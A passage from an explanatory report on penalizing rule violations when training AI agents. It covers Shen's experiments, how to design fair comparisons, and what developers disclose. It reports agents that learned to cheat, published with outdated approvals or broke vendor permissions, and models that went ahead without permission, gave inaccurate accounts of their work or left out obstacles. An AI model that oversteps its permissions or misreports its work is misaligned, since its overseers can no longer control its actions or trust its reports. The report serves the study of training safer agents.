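The same penalty had much less effect on agents that had already learned to cheat, as the earlier API result showed. Shen found similar results on two other tasks when continuing training with and without the penalty. The Workshop task has the same structure as the allocation task but different documents and tool names.

| Task | Violating attempts, no penalty | Violating attempts, penalty | Authorized work, no penalty | Authorized work, penalty |
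|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | 92% | 71% | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Allocation | 90% | 65% | 0.661 | 0.767 |
| Workshop | 96% | 73% | 0.678 | 0.734 |

The repair was partial in every case and left most violations in place, but authorized work barely changed on API tasks and increased on the other two types. These results don't suggest that the agent had to give up authorized work to comply. On this evidence, it's better to include the penalty from the start, although Shen didn't test whether longer training or a larger λ would have removed the remaining violations.

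### Transfer to changing approvals

A rule can also change while the agent is working. In Shen's release tasks, the agent processes data and publishes the result. Publishing requires a current test report and approval. Partway through, the owner changes the testing rule, and a later review replaces the approval. The result is still correct, but its test report and approval are out of date.

In one example, the agent trained on task reward published with the old approval. The penalized agent produced a new report, obtained a new approval and then published. Neither agent had trained on release tasks, only on API and allocation tasks. The table gives safe completion under restricted permission:

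| Setting | Untrained | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test rule and approval change | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| Permission to use an outside vendor changes too | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |
| The approval itself creates new requirements | not reported | 27.1% | 62.5% |

In the first two settings, every agent completed all the work in every attempt, so the added compliance did not reduce output. The agents also had little reward to lose by complying. In the first setting, the unpenalized agent broke a rule in 30 of 64 attempts, but only six of those violations earned more than a compliant agent could have. Most of the violations seem to have come from careless handling of out-of-date paperwork, which an agent can correct without giving up any reward.

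The gain was smaller when vendor permission changed as well, and the penalized agent still broke a rule in 28 of 64 attempts. Transfer from the validation task to the allocation task was even weaker. On new allocation tasks, the agent penalized during validation training broke a rule in 39 of 62 attempts, compared with 46 for the agent trained without the penalty. The untrained model also broke a rule in 39, so the penalty kept training from increasing violations but didn't reduce them below the untrained model's level.

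### What a fair comparison needs

A developer needs two runs that differ only in the penalty to tell whether the penalty lowered task success, because other settings can also change success. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, can change it by more than many of the effects above. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* measured the learning rate's effect on MiniWoB, a set of small browser tasks such as clicking through a menu or filling in a field. The agent was Qwen3-VL-4B reading pages as text, and the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty.

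| Learning rate | Success on 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 49.1% |
| 0.000003 | 52.7% |
| 0.000005 | 49.1% |
| 0.00001 | 33.3% |
| 0.00002 | 0% |

If a developer had added a safety penalty to the run with a learning rate of 0.00001 and compared it with an unpenalized run at 0.000003, success would have been 19 points lower in the penalized run even if the penalty had no effect. The violation rate would have been misleading too. At the highest learning rate, 98% of attempts ended in output that the browser couldn't execute. An agent in that state deletes no records, so its measured violation rate would be zero.

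Matching the learning rates may not make the comparison fair, because a penalty can produce updates in groups that would otherwise have had none, so the penalized model changes more at the same learning rate. It's safer to try several learning rates for each version and compare the best of each, with the same starting model, tasks and number of attempts. Shen's repair experiment got an important part of this right by continuing to train the comparison agent too, which kept the effect of the penalty from being mixed up with the effect of extra training.

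Several training seeds are also necessary. In the MiniWoB study, one GRPO run seemed to beat the starting model by 5.1 points over 275 attempts, with p = 0.001 on a simple test that treated attempts at the same task as independent. The result was no longer convincing once attempts were grouped by task. The researchers then repeated the run with six training seeds. Success rates ranged from 45.5% to 52.7% and averaged 49.7%, almost exactly the starting model's rate.

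Shen trained one agent for each condition, so noise could explain the loss of 0.034 in authorized work, though the difference in safe completion between 25.0% and 91.7% is too large for noise to explain.

The agent also has to be able to learn the tasks. If its success rate stays near zero without the penalty, it can't fall much further with the penalty, so the penalty will seem not to reduce success. On the 11 tasks above, GRPO produced no credible gain. The researchers then chose ten other tasks on which the model did better when it sampled its actions than when it always took the most likely one. On these, GRPO raised success from 20% to 42%. They recommend measuring the gap between sampling and always taking the most likely action before training, and the same check would help a developer choose tasks for a penalty experiment. The tasks should also have a lawful solution, as Shen's do.

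Shen used only λ = 1, so the experiments don't show whether a smaller penalty would have preserved some authorized work or a larger one would have removed the last violations. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of simulated control tasks, treats penalties more carefully than many papers that use them as a baseline. It compares its method with penalties of 1 and 1,000 over ten training seeds, with matching settings wherever possible. On the quadrotor task, the penalized agent starts from a policy that can already fly, so the result doesn't depend on a poor start. But two values so far apart could easily miss the best penalty.

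A full sweep would report safe completion and authorized work at each λ, including λ = 0.

Finally, the detector that scores the final test should be different from the one used in training. Shen used the same checks for both. These checks are programs that read a history the agent can't edit, so they are harder to fool than a judge model. A separate check verified the real work. But if a program missed some way of breaking a rule, the penalty wouldn't discourage that violation and the test wouldn't count it.

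### What developers disclose about penalties

Large developers report that their agents are getting safer, but it's hard to tell how much of this comes from penalties. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. OpenAI credits changes ranging from the pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning." That grading could include a penalty for unauthorized actions, but the overview doesn't mention one or compare versions of the model graded in different ways. A later note in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

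The other developers' statements covered earlier don't settle this either. Anthropic repairs training environments that encourage workarounds, which doesn't necessarily involve subtracting anything from the reward. Google has a policy of not training against its monitors, but it may still use other penalties.

There is better evidence that finishing tasks and complying with rules conflict in frontier models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI dropped a planned October release after tests in which the model carried on without asking for permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The model was also less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and according to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between more persistence and less unauthorized behavior. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon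 models* (2026) had already warned that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

The later GPT-6.2 models improved more clearly in capability than in alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes both new models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An obstacle might be a missing file that kept the agent from finishing.

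This matters when measuring how much compliance reduces task success. An agent that stops at a limit and explains why is much more useful than one that stops silently, but both count as failures without a violation. A judge that relies on the agent's own report might even count the silent stop as a success.
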